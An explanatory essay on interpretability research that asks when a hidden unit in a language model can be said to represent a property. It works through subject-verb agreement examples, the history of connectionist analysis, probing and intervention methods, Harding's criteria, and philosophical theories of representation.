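# How to tell whether a hidden unit in a language model is meaningful

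## Hidden units and the first attempts to say what they mean

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities using layers of numbers, called hidden layers because they are neither input nor output. A hidden unit is any part of a hidden layer that someone proposes has a meaning: a single number, a weighted mixture of several numbers, or a group of them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, want to know whether a given unit stands for something, such as the subject of a sentence being plural. They can't tell this from a value such as 0.82 alone.

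The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" is a convenient test of number agreement, the match between subject and verb. English requires "are" after it, because the subject, "keys", is plural. The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that relied on the last noun would give "is" the higher probability. A model that gives "are" the higher probability in many sentences of this kind must carry the subject's number across the words in between, and it can do that only in its hidden layers.

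### What a neuron computes

A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer. It receives numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from input $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. The neuron's activation $a_j$ is its value at one position of one text. In the networks of the 1980s, $f$ was usually the logistic function, $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. With two inputs of 1, weights of 2 and −0.5 and no constant, the sum is 1.5 and the activation is about 0.82. Without the nonlinearity, the hidden layers would add nothing, because a stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum of the inputs.

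Networks differ in how their layers connect. Recurrent networks, which were the usual choice for neural language models until transformers displaced them in the late 2010s, read a text one word at a time. Elman (1990) built a simple version in *Finding Structure in Time*. After each word, the network copies its hidden activations into a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden layer together with the next word. When the network reads "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", its hidden activations therefore depend on that word and on whatever remains from the earlier words.

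In practice, what remains of earlier words fades quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the dominant recurrent design of the 2010s, adds memory cells and gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current word and the previous state. Gates set how much of a cell's old value to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. A cell that stored "plural subject" could hold its value across "to the cabinet" if its keep-gate stayed near 1. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) cites 2016 work by Tal Linzen and colleagues, in which LSTM language models captured subject-verb agreement in many common cases but needed direct training on agreement for the harder ones.

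Transformers, the design behind current language models, drop the word-by-word copying. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the parts. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer then adds two things to it:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

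The term $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions (in the example, from "keys" to "cabinet"). The term $m^{(i)}$ is the output of an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, a small network with its own hidden layer that processes each position separately. In a transformer, "neuron" normally means one unit of that hidden layer, before the MLP mixes the layer's activations and adds the result to the stream. In the Llama 3 models that Arora and colleagues study, $f$ is not logistic, and each neuron passes one weighted sum through $f$ and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

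### Why the numbers have no labels

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that, with refinements, still trains these networks. It compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Only the output has a target, which for a language model is the word that actually came next in the training text. No step of the procedure specifies, for example, that neuron 12 should be high after a plural subject. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, noted that hidden units in general represent neither inputs nor outputs, so training never supplies values for them.

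If two neurons in the same layer of a trained network, say neurons 5 and 12, are swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. So a neuron's index has no meaning, and two networks with identical behaviour may store the subject's grammatical number in different neurons.

Even so, the activations are not arbitrary. A network that predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" has to carry the information that the subject is plural somehow, and training favours weights that do so. Training does not specify what form that information takes, so researchers have to examine the network to find out.

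### Hinton's family trees

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was one of the first people to look at what hidden units mean. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians. The trees contain 104 facts about twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output the matching relative or relatives. For "Colin" and "has aunt", for example, it had to switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts.

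Each person had one input unit, so the input didn't encode any similarities between people. The 24 person units fed into just six neurons, and Hinton interpreted those six from their incoming weights. The network had not been given any categories for the people, but the first neuron separated the English from the Italians. The second encoded generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family.

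None of the six neurons encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. They probably didn't encode it because every relationship term already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person is redundant. In the separate group of six neurons that received the relationship, one only predicted the sex of the answer. The neurons encoded what the task needed, which may not be what a human observer would list first.

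Hinton trained the network twice on 100 of the facts, from different random starting weights, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Relying on pairwise correlations between inputs and outputs would have led to wrong answers on these test cases, so the result suggests that the network had learned the structure of the families, though eight answers are not many. Hinton's neurons were also easier to interpret than those in later models. Every input unit had a known name, so a neuron's incoming weights could be read as a table of people, and Hinton had made all the weights shrink slightly after each update so that only the useful ones stayed large. A neuron deep inside a transformer receives its input from thousands of unnamed coordinates.

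Hinton wrote that, to interpret a label like "old", one can list the people for whom the neuron is active and ask whether dividing people up in that way helps to express the regularities of the domain. He added that one need not say that activity in the neuron means that the person is old. Others can then check the label without having to decide whether the network understands age.

### Local and distributed representation

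Hinton's network represents each person as a pattern across six neurons, but some of those neurons also have a readable meaning of their own. The network therefore falls between two extremes, local and distributed representation. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit, so one neuron would stand for "plural" and another for "keys". In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts.

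Distributed patterns are economical. Ten on-off units can stand for ten concepts locally, but they have 1,024 different patterns. Similar concepts can also have similar patterns, so that what a network learns about one carries over to the other. The cost falls on the person who inspects the units one by one and may find nothing to name. (Modern work calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that look unrelated, and a common explanation, superposition, is that the layer stores more properties than it has neurons.)

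Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, turned this into a general claim about networks as models of intuitive thought. He hypothesized that conscious concepts correspond to complex patterns over many units, and that single units lie below the level of concepts. One of his examples is a network that turns English verbs into their past tense. We would describe the task in terms of words such as "go" and "went", but the network's input units stand for fine-grained features of sound, such as a rounded sound between a front one and a back one, and "go" is a large pattern over these units. Researchers had chosen those features by hand. Smolensky conceded that there was no systematic way to say what hidden units represent when they learn their own features.

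The same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a strong objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They granted that the states of such networks represent things but denied that this was enough. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chases the cat can also think that the cat chases the dog. A system of structured symbols explains this easily, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. If the representations in a network have no parts, nothing in the design explains why one ability should bring the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks are not the right theory of thinking and at best describe the machinery on which a symbol system runs. They added that theories with units below the level of concepts merely "slice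 them thinner", and that symbolic theories had long used fine-grained features too.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought that the difference between local and distributed representation would usually matter little to their argument. Smolensky disagreed, replying that they had overlooked that a distributed pattern can have constituents. Hinton had already described units that stand for a feature in a role, such as "the agent is male", and with units like these the dog as chaser and the dog as chased contribute differently to the overall pattern. Smolensky also rejected the "mere machinery" reading, which would be correct if symbolic descriptions were exact and complete. He expected exact laws only at the level of units, with symbolic descriptions as approximations, and he accepted that being wrong about this would be a real defeat for the programme.

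The debate was about human minds, and neither argument establishes what a particular neuron encodes. If Smolensky is right, though, investigators should expect to find neurons that no English word describes. A neuron that encodes nothing would look the same, so failing to find a word for a single neuron is weak evidence either way, and investigators have to examine the patterns directly.

### Elman's patterns

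Elman's 1990 network had 150 hidden neurons and was trained to predict the next word in very short artificial sentences, such as "woman smash plate". The sentences totaled about 27,500 words and used a vocabulary of 29. As in Hinton's network, the input coding made all words equally different from one another. After training, Elman recorded the 150 activations at every word and averaged them for each word in the vocabulary. He then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items first and then joins the groups into a tree. The tree split into nouns and verbs. The nouns split further into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the verbs according to whether they take an object.

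Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out a possible flaw. The activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns follow different words than verbs do, so averaging over contexts could produce tidy clusters even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered the individual occurrences as well, and no occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch. That removes the worry about averaging, although the same analysis of an untrained network would be a more direct check. In another test, he replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", without further training. The activations for "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as those for "man" had, which shows how much the activations reflect the context as well as the word.

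Elman himself concluded that meaning lies in the whole pattern of activation, and that the activation of one node may be uninterpretable on its own.

A year later, Elman (1991) studied subject-verb agreement in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, using a network with 70 hidden units and a small artificial language with relative clauses and no articles. In pilot runs the network failed when trained on the full language at once, so training started with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. Elman analyzed the hidden units' recorded activations with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

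A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the values of the neurons in a layer. It can represent a property that no single neuron represents. Suppose that two neurons take the values (0.2, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.2) after singular subjects, and (0.4, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.4) after plural ones. No threshold on either neuron separates the two cases, but the sum of the two neurons is 0.8 after singular subjects and 1.2 after plural ones.

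Elman compared two sentences that were new to the network, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The hidden states for the two sentences differed along the second principal component from the first noun through "who boys chase", then converged after the main verb. Agreement requires the subject's number over exactly that stretch, just as a reader of "the keys to the cabinet" has to remember that "keys" is plural. Elman presented the result as evidence against the feeling that "distributed" implies "unanalyzable". The first and third components together distinguished the kinds of verb, and the first and eleventh showed how deeply a clause was embedded, though this encoding degraded after about three levels. The eleventh component accounts for far less of the variation than the second, so the amount of variation a component explains is a poor guide to its importance.

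The evidence for the number result has gaps. "Boy" and "boys" are different words, so this pair of sentences cannot fully separate a trace of number from a trace of which noun came first, although the convergence at the verb favours number. Elman also chose the component after looking at the plots, and he observed the activations without changing them. Hidden patterns can also carry more information than the output requires. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same type of network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden patterns encoded information about the whole path through the string. Discussing this group's work, Elman remarked that such networks keep distinctions the task never requires.

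### Two measures

Belinkov and Glass consider plotting activations over time, clustering them and projecting them onto informative directions to be still relevant methods. Later work has added ways to measure what Elman judged by eye, including the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. This later work repeatedly uses two quantities from information theory.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing, such as a neuron's activation, reduces uncertainty about another, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose half of all subjects are plural, and a neuron is active for 90 percent of the plural ones and 10 percent of the singular ones. Knowing whether the neuron is active then gives about 0.53 bits of information about number, compared with 1 bit if it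 were active for every plural subject and no singular ones.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next words, $P$, is from another, $Q$. It equals $\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$ and is zero only when the two are identical. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2 after "The keys to the cabinet", and changing one activation makes both 0.5, the divergence of the new distribution from the original is about 0.32 bits.

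## Stating the claim: unreadable, unused and meaningless are different things

Suppose an investigator records one neuron's activation on a few hundred sentences, reads the sentences with the highest values, and can't say what they have in common. The investigator may call the neuron meaningless. That could mean any of four things:

- The neuron carries no information about the property of interest, here whether the subject is singular or plural.
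- The neuron carries the information, but the rest of the model makes no use of it.
- The neuron affects the output but has no content, so there is nothing about a sentence that its activation could get right or wrong.
- No short description in ordinary words fits the neuron.

The failed inspection is some evidence that no ordinary description fits, but very little evidence about the rest of the list. To show that the neuron carries no information about grammatical number, the investigator has to compare its values over many singular and plural subjects. To show that the model doesn't use the information, the investigator has to change the activation and look at the output. Whether the neuron has content depends on a standard, from outside the neuron, for what would count as an error.

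The claim that a neuron "carries no information" is also almost never true without qualification. The activations in a language model depend only on the text, so a neuron carries some information about the text unless its value never changes. The claim therefore needs to name the property that the neuron carries no information about.

### Two unreadable units and a useless one

Let $n$ be the subject's number, +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let $a$ be its animacy, +1 for living things and −1 for objects. Assume that both values of each are equally likely and that number and animacy are independent. A layer contains three units:

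$$h_1 = n + a \qquad h_2 = n - a \qquad h_3 = n$$

Later layers receive $h_1$ and $h_2$. All the outgoing weights of $h_3$ are zero, so nothing receives it.

| Subject | $n$ | $a$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dogs | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| the keys | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| the dog | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| the key | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

An investigator who saw only the $h_1$ column would have a hard time with it. It has the value 0 for "the keys" and for "the dog", which differ in both number and animacy. Without $h_1$, the uncertainty about number is 1 bit. In half of the cases $h_1$ is 2 or −2, which settles the number, and in the other half it is 0, which leaves singular and plural equally likely. So the mutual information is

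$$I(n;h_1) = H(n) - H(n \mid h_1) = 1 - \left(\tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 1\right) = 0.5 \text{ bit}$$

where $H$ stands for uncertainty in bits. The same calculation gives 0.5 bit for $h_2$.

But the next layer receives both units, and $(h_1 + h_2)/2 = n$. Every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron with weights of ½ and ½ recovers grammatical number. For "The keys to the cabinet", $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 2, so half their sum is +1, which means plural. Another neuron with weights of ½ and −½ recovers animacy.

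The four subjects form a square with its sides parallel to the axes when the axes are $n$ and $a$. The same square stands on one corner when the axes are $h_1$ and $h_2$, but the layer has lost no information. Trained networks can have this problem too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the answers. In earlier work, Geiger and others couldn't match those steps to any sets of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

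The unit $h_3$, by contrast, is readable but unused. It carries the full 1 bit about number, and anyone who plotted its values would see two clean groups and might call it a number neuron. But setting $h_3$ to 50 would not change any next-word probability, because its outgoing weights are all zero. Real neurons rarely have outgoing weights of exactly zero, but milder cases are plausible, given Elman's remark that recurrent networks keep distinctions the task never requires.

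Testing a change to $h_1$ on only one sentence can also be misleading. Setting $h_1$ to zero on "The keys to the cabinet" does nothing, because it is already zero. On "The dogs near the cabinet", the same change reduces the sum of the two units to 0 and removes the subject's grammatical number. The model relies on $h_1$ for half of all subjects, and the running example is in the other half.

Measuring neurons one at a time can do even worse. Let $q$ be +1 for questions and −1 for statements, with both equally likely and independent of number. Suppose one neuron holds $q$ and another holds $q \times n$. Each neuron alone gives exactly 0 bits about number, but their product is exactly $n$. A single weighted sum can't multiply, so the next layer would need more computation than that to recover the number. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the correct measurement of 0 bits in each neuron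 that the layer carries no information about number.

### Vehicles and contents

In the example, the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ carries the subject's grammatical number, and neither unit alone does. In philosophy of mind, the vehicle of a representation is what carries the content, and the content is what the vehicle is about. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the coast they depict is the content. Here the vehicle is $h_1 + h_2$ and the content, if it has any, is that the subject is plural.

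*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for interpretability researchers, recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content because the field uses the word "feature" for both. In a 2020 paper on image networks by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are sometimes parts of the network, joined by weights, and sometimes things in the picture, such as a dog's head. "This model has no number feature" could therefore mean that nobody has found the vehicle that represents number, or that nothing in the model represents it.

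Saying what gives a vehicle its content is harder. Correlation isn't enough, because smoke is a good sign of fire but doesn't represent it (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022, *What does it mean to represent?*). Adding that the state must have effects doesn't help much. In a row of falling dominoes, the second tile's fall is a reliable sign that the first has fallen, and it completely explains why the third falls, but it doesn't represent the first tile's fall.

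Neither example allows for error. Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *The Philosophy of Language Models* with the example of a frog. Flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and associate it with Jerry Fodor.

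The usual solution appeals to function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines teleological theories as those that make content depend at least partly on functions. Learning is central to Fred Dretske's version from the 1980s, in which a state can acquire the function of indicating something when learning puts it in control of behaviour because it indicates that thing. Ruth Millikan instead emphasized whoever uses the state. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her idea with monkeys' calls. One monkey produces the call and the others, its consumers, respond. Their behaviour fixes what the call means, because the call is true in the circumstance in which their response would be appropriate. More recently, Nicholas Shea has required that a state carry correlational information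 and that this information help explain how the system succeeds at a task that learning or selection has stabilized. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies these requirements to machine learning and keeps the emphasis on the downstream parts that use a state.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training selects a network's internal states for their effects. The states thereby acquire functions, so activating one for the wrong thing counts as a mistake. The argument has less to establish for grammatical number, because number is a property of the text. Whether a model represents the subject as plural doesn't depend on whether a model trained on text can refer to dogs and cabinets.

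### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this philosophical work into conditions that an experiment can approximate. Harding takes a model that performs a task, such as choosing verbs, on a set of sentences, and cuts it at some layer. The part below the cut turns a sentence into a list of activations $h$, and the part above, the downstream system, turns $h$ into an output. The proposed vehicle is the whole pattern of activations over all the sentences, because one list of numbers is informative only given a way to decode it. (An investigator learns nothing from $h_1 = 0$ without knowing the other values.) The pattern represents a property $Z$ of the sentences, such as subject number, if it satisfies three criteria.

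*Information.* The pattern must carry information about $Z$, which means that

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

must be high enough. Calculating this directly for thousands of neurons is hopeless, so Harding trains a probe to predict $Z$ from $h$. The probe's expected loss on unseen sentences, in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, $H(Z \mid h)$. If subject number has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a probe reaches a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. This works in only one direction. A probe that fails may just be a bad probe.

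*Use.* The model must use that information to perform the task. The test is an intervention that Harding calls *ablate*, which is more selective than switching neurons off. It replaces $h$ with altered activations $h'$ that make number less certain and leave everything else alone. Formally, every successful probe $g_Z$ that is a plausible stand-in for the way the downstream system decodes number must become less certain:

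$$H(g_Z(h')) > H(g_Z(h))$$

And for every other property $Y$, the predictions of the corresponding probes must barely move, as measured by KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(h')\big) \approx 0$$

The model uses the information if the output then gets worse "in an expected way".

In the worked example, a suitable intervention replaces $h_1$ with $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ and $h_2$ with $(h_2 - h_1)/2$. For "the keys", the pair (0, 2) becomes (−1, 1). The sum is now 0, which removes the information about grammatical number, but half the difference is still −1, which marks the subject as inanimate. Setting both units to zero would have removed animacy as well, so we couldn't tell which loss had caused the damage.

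The phrase "in an expected way" excludes changes that only make the output worse. In a case Harding credits to an anonymous referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with 99 percent on "is" and 1 percent on "are". If removing information about number changes the split to 50 and 50, the model was using number. If the result is 99 percent on "was" and 1 percent on "were", the output may well be worse, but the verb still agrees with the subject, so the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense. Damage on sentences where number can't matter also suggests that the intervention has disturbed something else.

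An intervention can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. In another of Harding's examples, an investigator removes grammatical number from the activations of BERT, an earlier transformer, on "The man with the children [blank] at us". As predicted, "waves" and "wave" become about equally likely. But the investigator hasn't noticed that the change also scrambled the information about which words depend on which. The verb might have lost its agreement because the subject's number was gone, or because the model no longer had a record of which noun was the subject. The condition on other properties is meant to rule out such side effects.

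*Misrepresentation.* It must be possible for the activations to be wrong about $Z$. A pattern with no information about number doesn't misrepresent it, since misrepresentation requires a working code with the wrong value in it. Harding's test is an intervention called *correct*, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true label $p_Z$ and again leaves other properties alone:

$$D_{KL}\big(p_Z\,\|\,g_Z(h')\big) < D_{KL}\big(p_Z\,\|\,g_Z(h)\big)$$

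The activations misrepresented the property if changing them to the correct value improves the output in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The key to the cabinets", and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0 and 2, the values for a plural subject. If changing them to −2 and 0, the values for a singular subject, makes "is" more likely than "are", the wrong number at this layer was responsible for the error. If nothing changes, the error probably arose somewhere else.

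Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for theories of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. They are also idealized, since nobody can train every plausible probe or list every property that an intervention should leave unchanged. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for many other properties, and comparing the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size. Support for a claim therefore comes in degrees, and the claim that "the model represents number" can rest on much more testing in one paper than in another.

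### "The key to the cabinets are"

Suppose a model makes this error, and a unit that is usually high after plural subjects is high here too. The unit's value is false if it means "the subject is plural". But the unit may instead mean "the last noun is plural", in which case its value is true, because "cabinets" is plural, and the model's mistake is choosing the verb on that basis.

Ordinary text makes these two readings hard to tell apart, because the subject and the last noun before the verb are usually both singular or both plural. If half of all subjects are plural and the two nouns match in 90 percent of sentences, a unit that perfectly copies the last noun's number carries about 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number. A unit that tracks the subject but is wrong at random a tenth of the time carries the same amount. The two units differ only in which sentences they get wrong,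 since the copying unit is wrong in every sentence where the nouns don't match and in no others.

So the investigator needs mismatched sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", and preferably longer ones too. "The keys to the cabinets by the door" has a plural subject and a singular last noun. In "The key to the cabinets by the door", the subject and last noun are both singular, which helps identify a unit that only detects whether a plural noun has appeared somewhere.

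Real units may well give mixed results. One might follow the subject in 95 of 100 mismatched sentences and the last noun in the other five. The description "the subject is plural" would then be wrong five times. Adding "except in these five sentences, where the last noun is" would remove the errors, but on that description the unit never misrepresents anything. Geiger and colleagues see that this problem is general, since we seem able to talk of misrepresentation only if we may prefer a description that fits less well. They suggest that the simpler description may predict more, or that the larger system may treat the deviations as errors and tend to correct them. Prediction seems the more useful reason here, because a list of five exceptions doesn't help predict what the unit will do in the 101st sentence. If the exceptions followed a pattern, such as a long phrase before the verb in all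 five, the more complicated description would start to be justified.

Correcting a model's output by changing a unit does not settle whether the unit misrepresented the input. Millière and Buckner discuss a model that produces a plural verb after a singular subject. A probe classifies the activations as plural, the investigator shifts them to singular, and the verb becomes singular. Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence of misrepresentation, but add that it presupposes a theory of what the unit is supposed to represent. They are right, because the unit might mean "the last noun is plural". If the model chose its verbs by the last noun, the unit could have been accurate and the same shift would still have corrected the verb.

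Harding's condition on other properties is more useful here. The investigator can train a second probe for the last noun's number and check that its prediction stays "plural" while the intervention changes the subject's number to "singular". If this is possible and the verb changes, the layer represents the two numbers separately, and the verb depends on the subject's. If every attempt to change one number changes the other, and the two were correlated in training, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

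Theories of content also differ on what a unit means if it always tracks the number of the last noun. If meaning depends on what the unit responds to, it means "the last noun is plural". On a theory like Millikan's, meaning depends on how the downstream layers use the unit. They choose "are", which is appropriate only when the subject is plural, so the unit can mean "the subject is plural" and be wrong in every sentence where the subject and the last noun differ in number. The same dispute arises over the frog, whose state responds to small dark moving things, although snapping at them is useful only when they are food. Philosophers have argued about this for decades and still propose solutions, including the one in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*.

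Training history won't always help either. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 work by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which the subject stands right next to its verb. In such text the subject is also the last noun before the verb, so training could not have favoured one over the other. The models still made the verb agree with the subject in new sentences where many words separated the two. This behaviour revealed which property the models followed, which their training history could not have done. Someone studying a unit should therefore report which sentences separate the candidate properties and what the unit did on them.

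### Is "represents" only the researcher's word?

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would reject any attempt to find meaningful units in a feedforward network, where activity runs only from input to output, because they think representation requires the ability to discover one's own errors. They imagine a network that has learned to judge the age of faces from wrinkles and longer ear lobes, and that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". In their view, the network made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles were there and it detected them. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake, by contrast, can look again and discover the error.

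The parallel with "cabinets" is close, and the objection is persuasive for a unit that always follows the last noun. It is weaker for a unit that follows the subject across ten intervening words and occasionally fails. A defender of functions can also reply that training gave the unit a job at which it sometimes fails. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's answer is that evolution gave the intestines the job of moving food along, and nobody thinks that they misrepresent a swallowed coin. Perhaps the better reply is that language models do receive later evidence. In "The key to the cabinets is", the word "is" indicates that a plural reading was wrong. An experiment could check whether the model's activations regularly reverse the earlier value at that point, and whether later predictions depend on the reversal. If both were true, the model would come close to meeting even this stricter requirement.

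Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, summarizes a broader complaint from the philosopher William Ramsey. Scientists often say that a state represents something when that thing regularly and reliably causes the state. Ramsey calls this the receptor notion. It covers the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex, but also the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects its prey. Ramsey's "job description challenge", which Ward (2026) restates, is to show that a state plays a distinctively representational role in the system. The agreement case has at least a candidate for that role, because the word "keys" is several positions back when the model chooses the verb, and something has to stand in for it. The case is clearest for recurrent networks, which can't go back to the word. A transformer's attention can, so there the investigator has to show that the verb depends on a stored value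 for number. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, reply to Ramsey more bluntly that such arguments are in dispute and that scientists shouldn't abandon lines of research because of them.

Frances Egan takes a middle position in *Deflating Mental Representation*. She accepts that vehicles are real causes of behaviour but treats their content as a "pragmatically motivated gloss", justified partly by the interests of the person giving the explanation. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* adds that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. On this view, the real explanation in the worked example would be that $h_1 + h_2$ raises the probability of "are", and "plural" would be a helpful label for human readers. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call realism about vehicles and pragmatism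 about content "uneasy bedfellows". *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan that in parts of neuroscience the content does explain something.

This dispute has little effect on experiments. Egan and a full realist would run the same interventions on the same units and expect the same results, but they would disagree about whether "the value was false" explains the wrong verb or only redescribes it.

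### Properties without a name

The unit $h_1$ has an exact description, even though it looked unreadable. It is 2 when the subject is both plural and animate, 0 when it is only one of these, and −2 when it is neither, so its value depends only on how many of the two properties the subject has. English has no word for that quantity because English speakers have no use for it, but speakers of other languages might. In Georgian, a plural subject normally takes a plural verb only when it is animate, which is the case where $h_1$ is 2.

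Harding expects some of the properties in a model to be quite "alien", with no obvious translation into existing concepts. Harding points to methods that search for them in the geometry of the activations or in what the texts that most activate a neuron have in common. A unit that encodes such a property can pass every test of whether it carries information and whether the model uses it. It can also misrepresent the property, provided someone can state the property well enough to identify a wrong value.

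Counting a unit as meaningful whenever it has a description would be too lenient, because every unit has one, even if it is only a list of the unit's activations on every text seen so far. Such a list predicts nothing about a new text, so it can't be wrong about one. A description, whether familiar or unfamiliar, should predict the unit's activation on sentences that weren't used to write it.

### A ladder of claims

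Claims about hidden units come in roughly four strengths, and each needs evidence that the weaker ones don't.

| Claim about the unit | Evidence it needs | Units in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with subject number | Its activation differs between singular and plural subjects, on sentences other than those that suggested the idea | $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ |
| Subject number can be decoded from it | A small classifier predicts number on unseen sentences, including mismatched ones, and can't do as well with arbitrary labels | $h_3$, or $h_1$ and $h_2$ together |
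| The model uses it for agreement | Changing the number it carries, and little else, changes the verb where number matters | $h_1$ and $h_2$ together |
| It represents subject number | In addition, a standard of error, wrong values that account for wrong verbs, and tests against rivals such as the last noun | Undecided, since the example contains no errors |

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish two aspects of correlation, sensitivity and specificity, in discussing a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The unit is sensitive if it responds whenever the bridge comes up, and specific if it responds strongly only then. The value $h_1 = 2$ is perfectly specific to plural subjects, but it occurs with only half of them. Most claims about a unit report only its sensitivity or only its specificity.

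Investigators most often overreach by moving from "can be decoded" to "is used". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this, and $h_3$ shows why. Interventions supply the missing evidence. For number, Millière and Buckner cite work in which erasing number information impaired agreement. But the size of an intervention matters. When the Anthropic researchers forced the bridge unit to ten times its normal maximum, the model output the claim that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz note, this shows that the unit can drive the output. It is weaker evidence about what the unit does at the values it takes in ordinary text.

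*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) is among the works that require more than an effect on the output to show that a unit represents something. Beckmann and Queloz summarize the requirement as follows: the model must exploit the unit in a way that explains its success at the task. Even if a unit met this requirement, that would not show that the model has the rule of agreement, which is the sort of tacit knowledge that Budding argues language models can acquire.

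Many practical questions depend only on whether the model uses the unit. Someone who wants to know whether deleting a unit will damage a model's grammar doesn't need to decide what the unit means. Any claim about a unit should name the unit, the property, the sentences it covers and a result that would count against it. Here is an example: "In English sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, the sum of neurons 5 and 12 is above 1 after plural subjects, whether the last noun before the verb is singular or plural, and lowering the sum to its usual value for singular subjects makes the model prefer 'is' to 'are'." A single set of sentences in which the subject and the last noun differ in number could show this claim to be false.

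## Choosing what to treat as the unit: a neuron, a direction or a group

Before testing any claim about a hidden unit, the investigator has to choose which unit to measure or change, and that choice can determine the result. In the worked example, testing $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately would find in each only half of the information about the subject's number that their sum carries.

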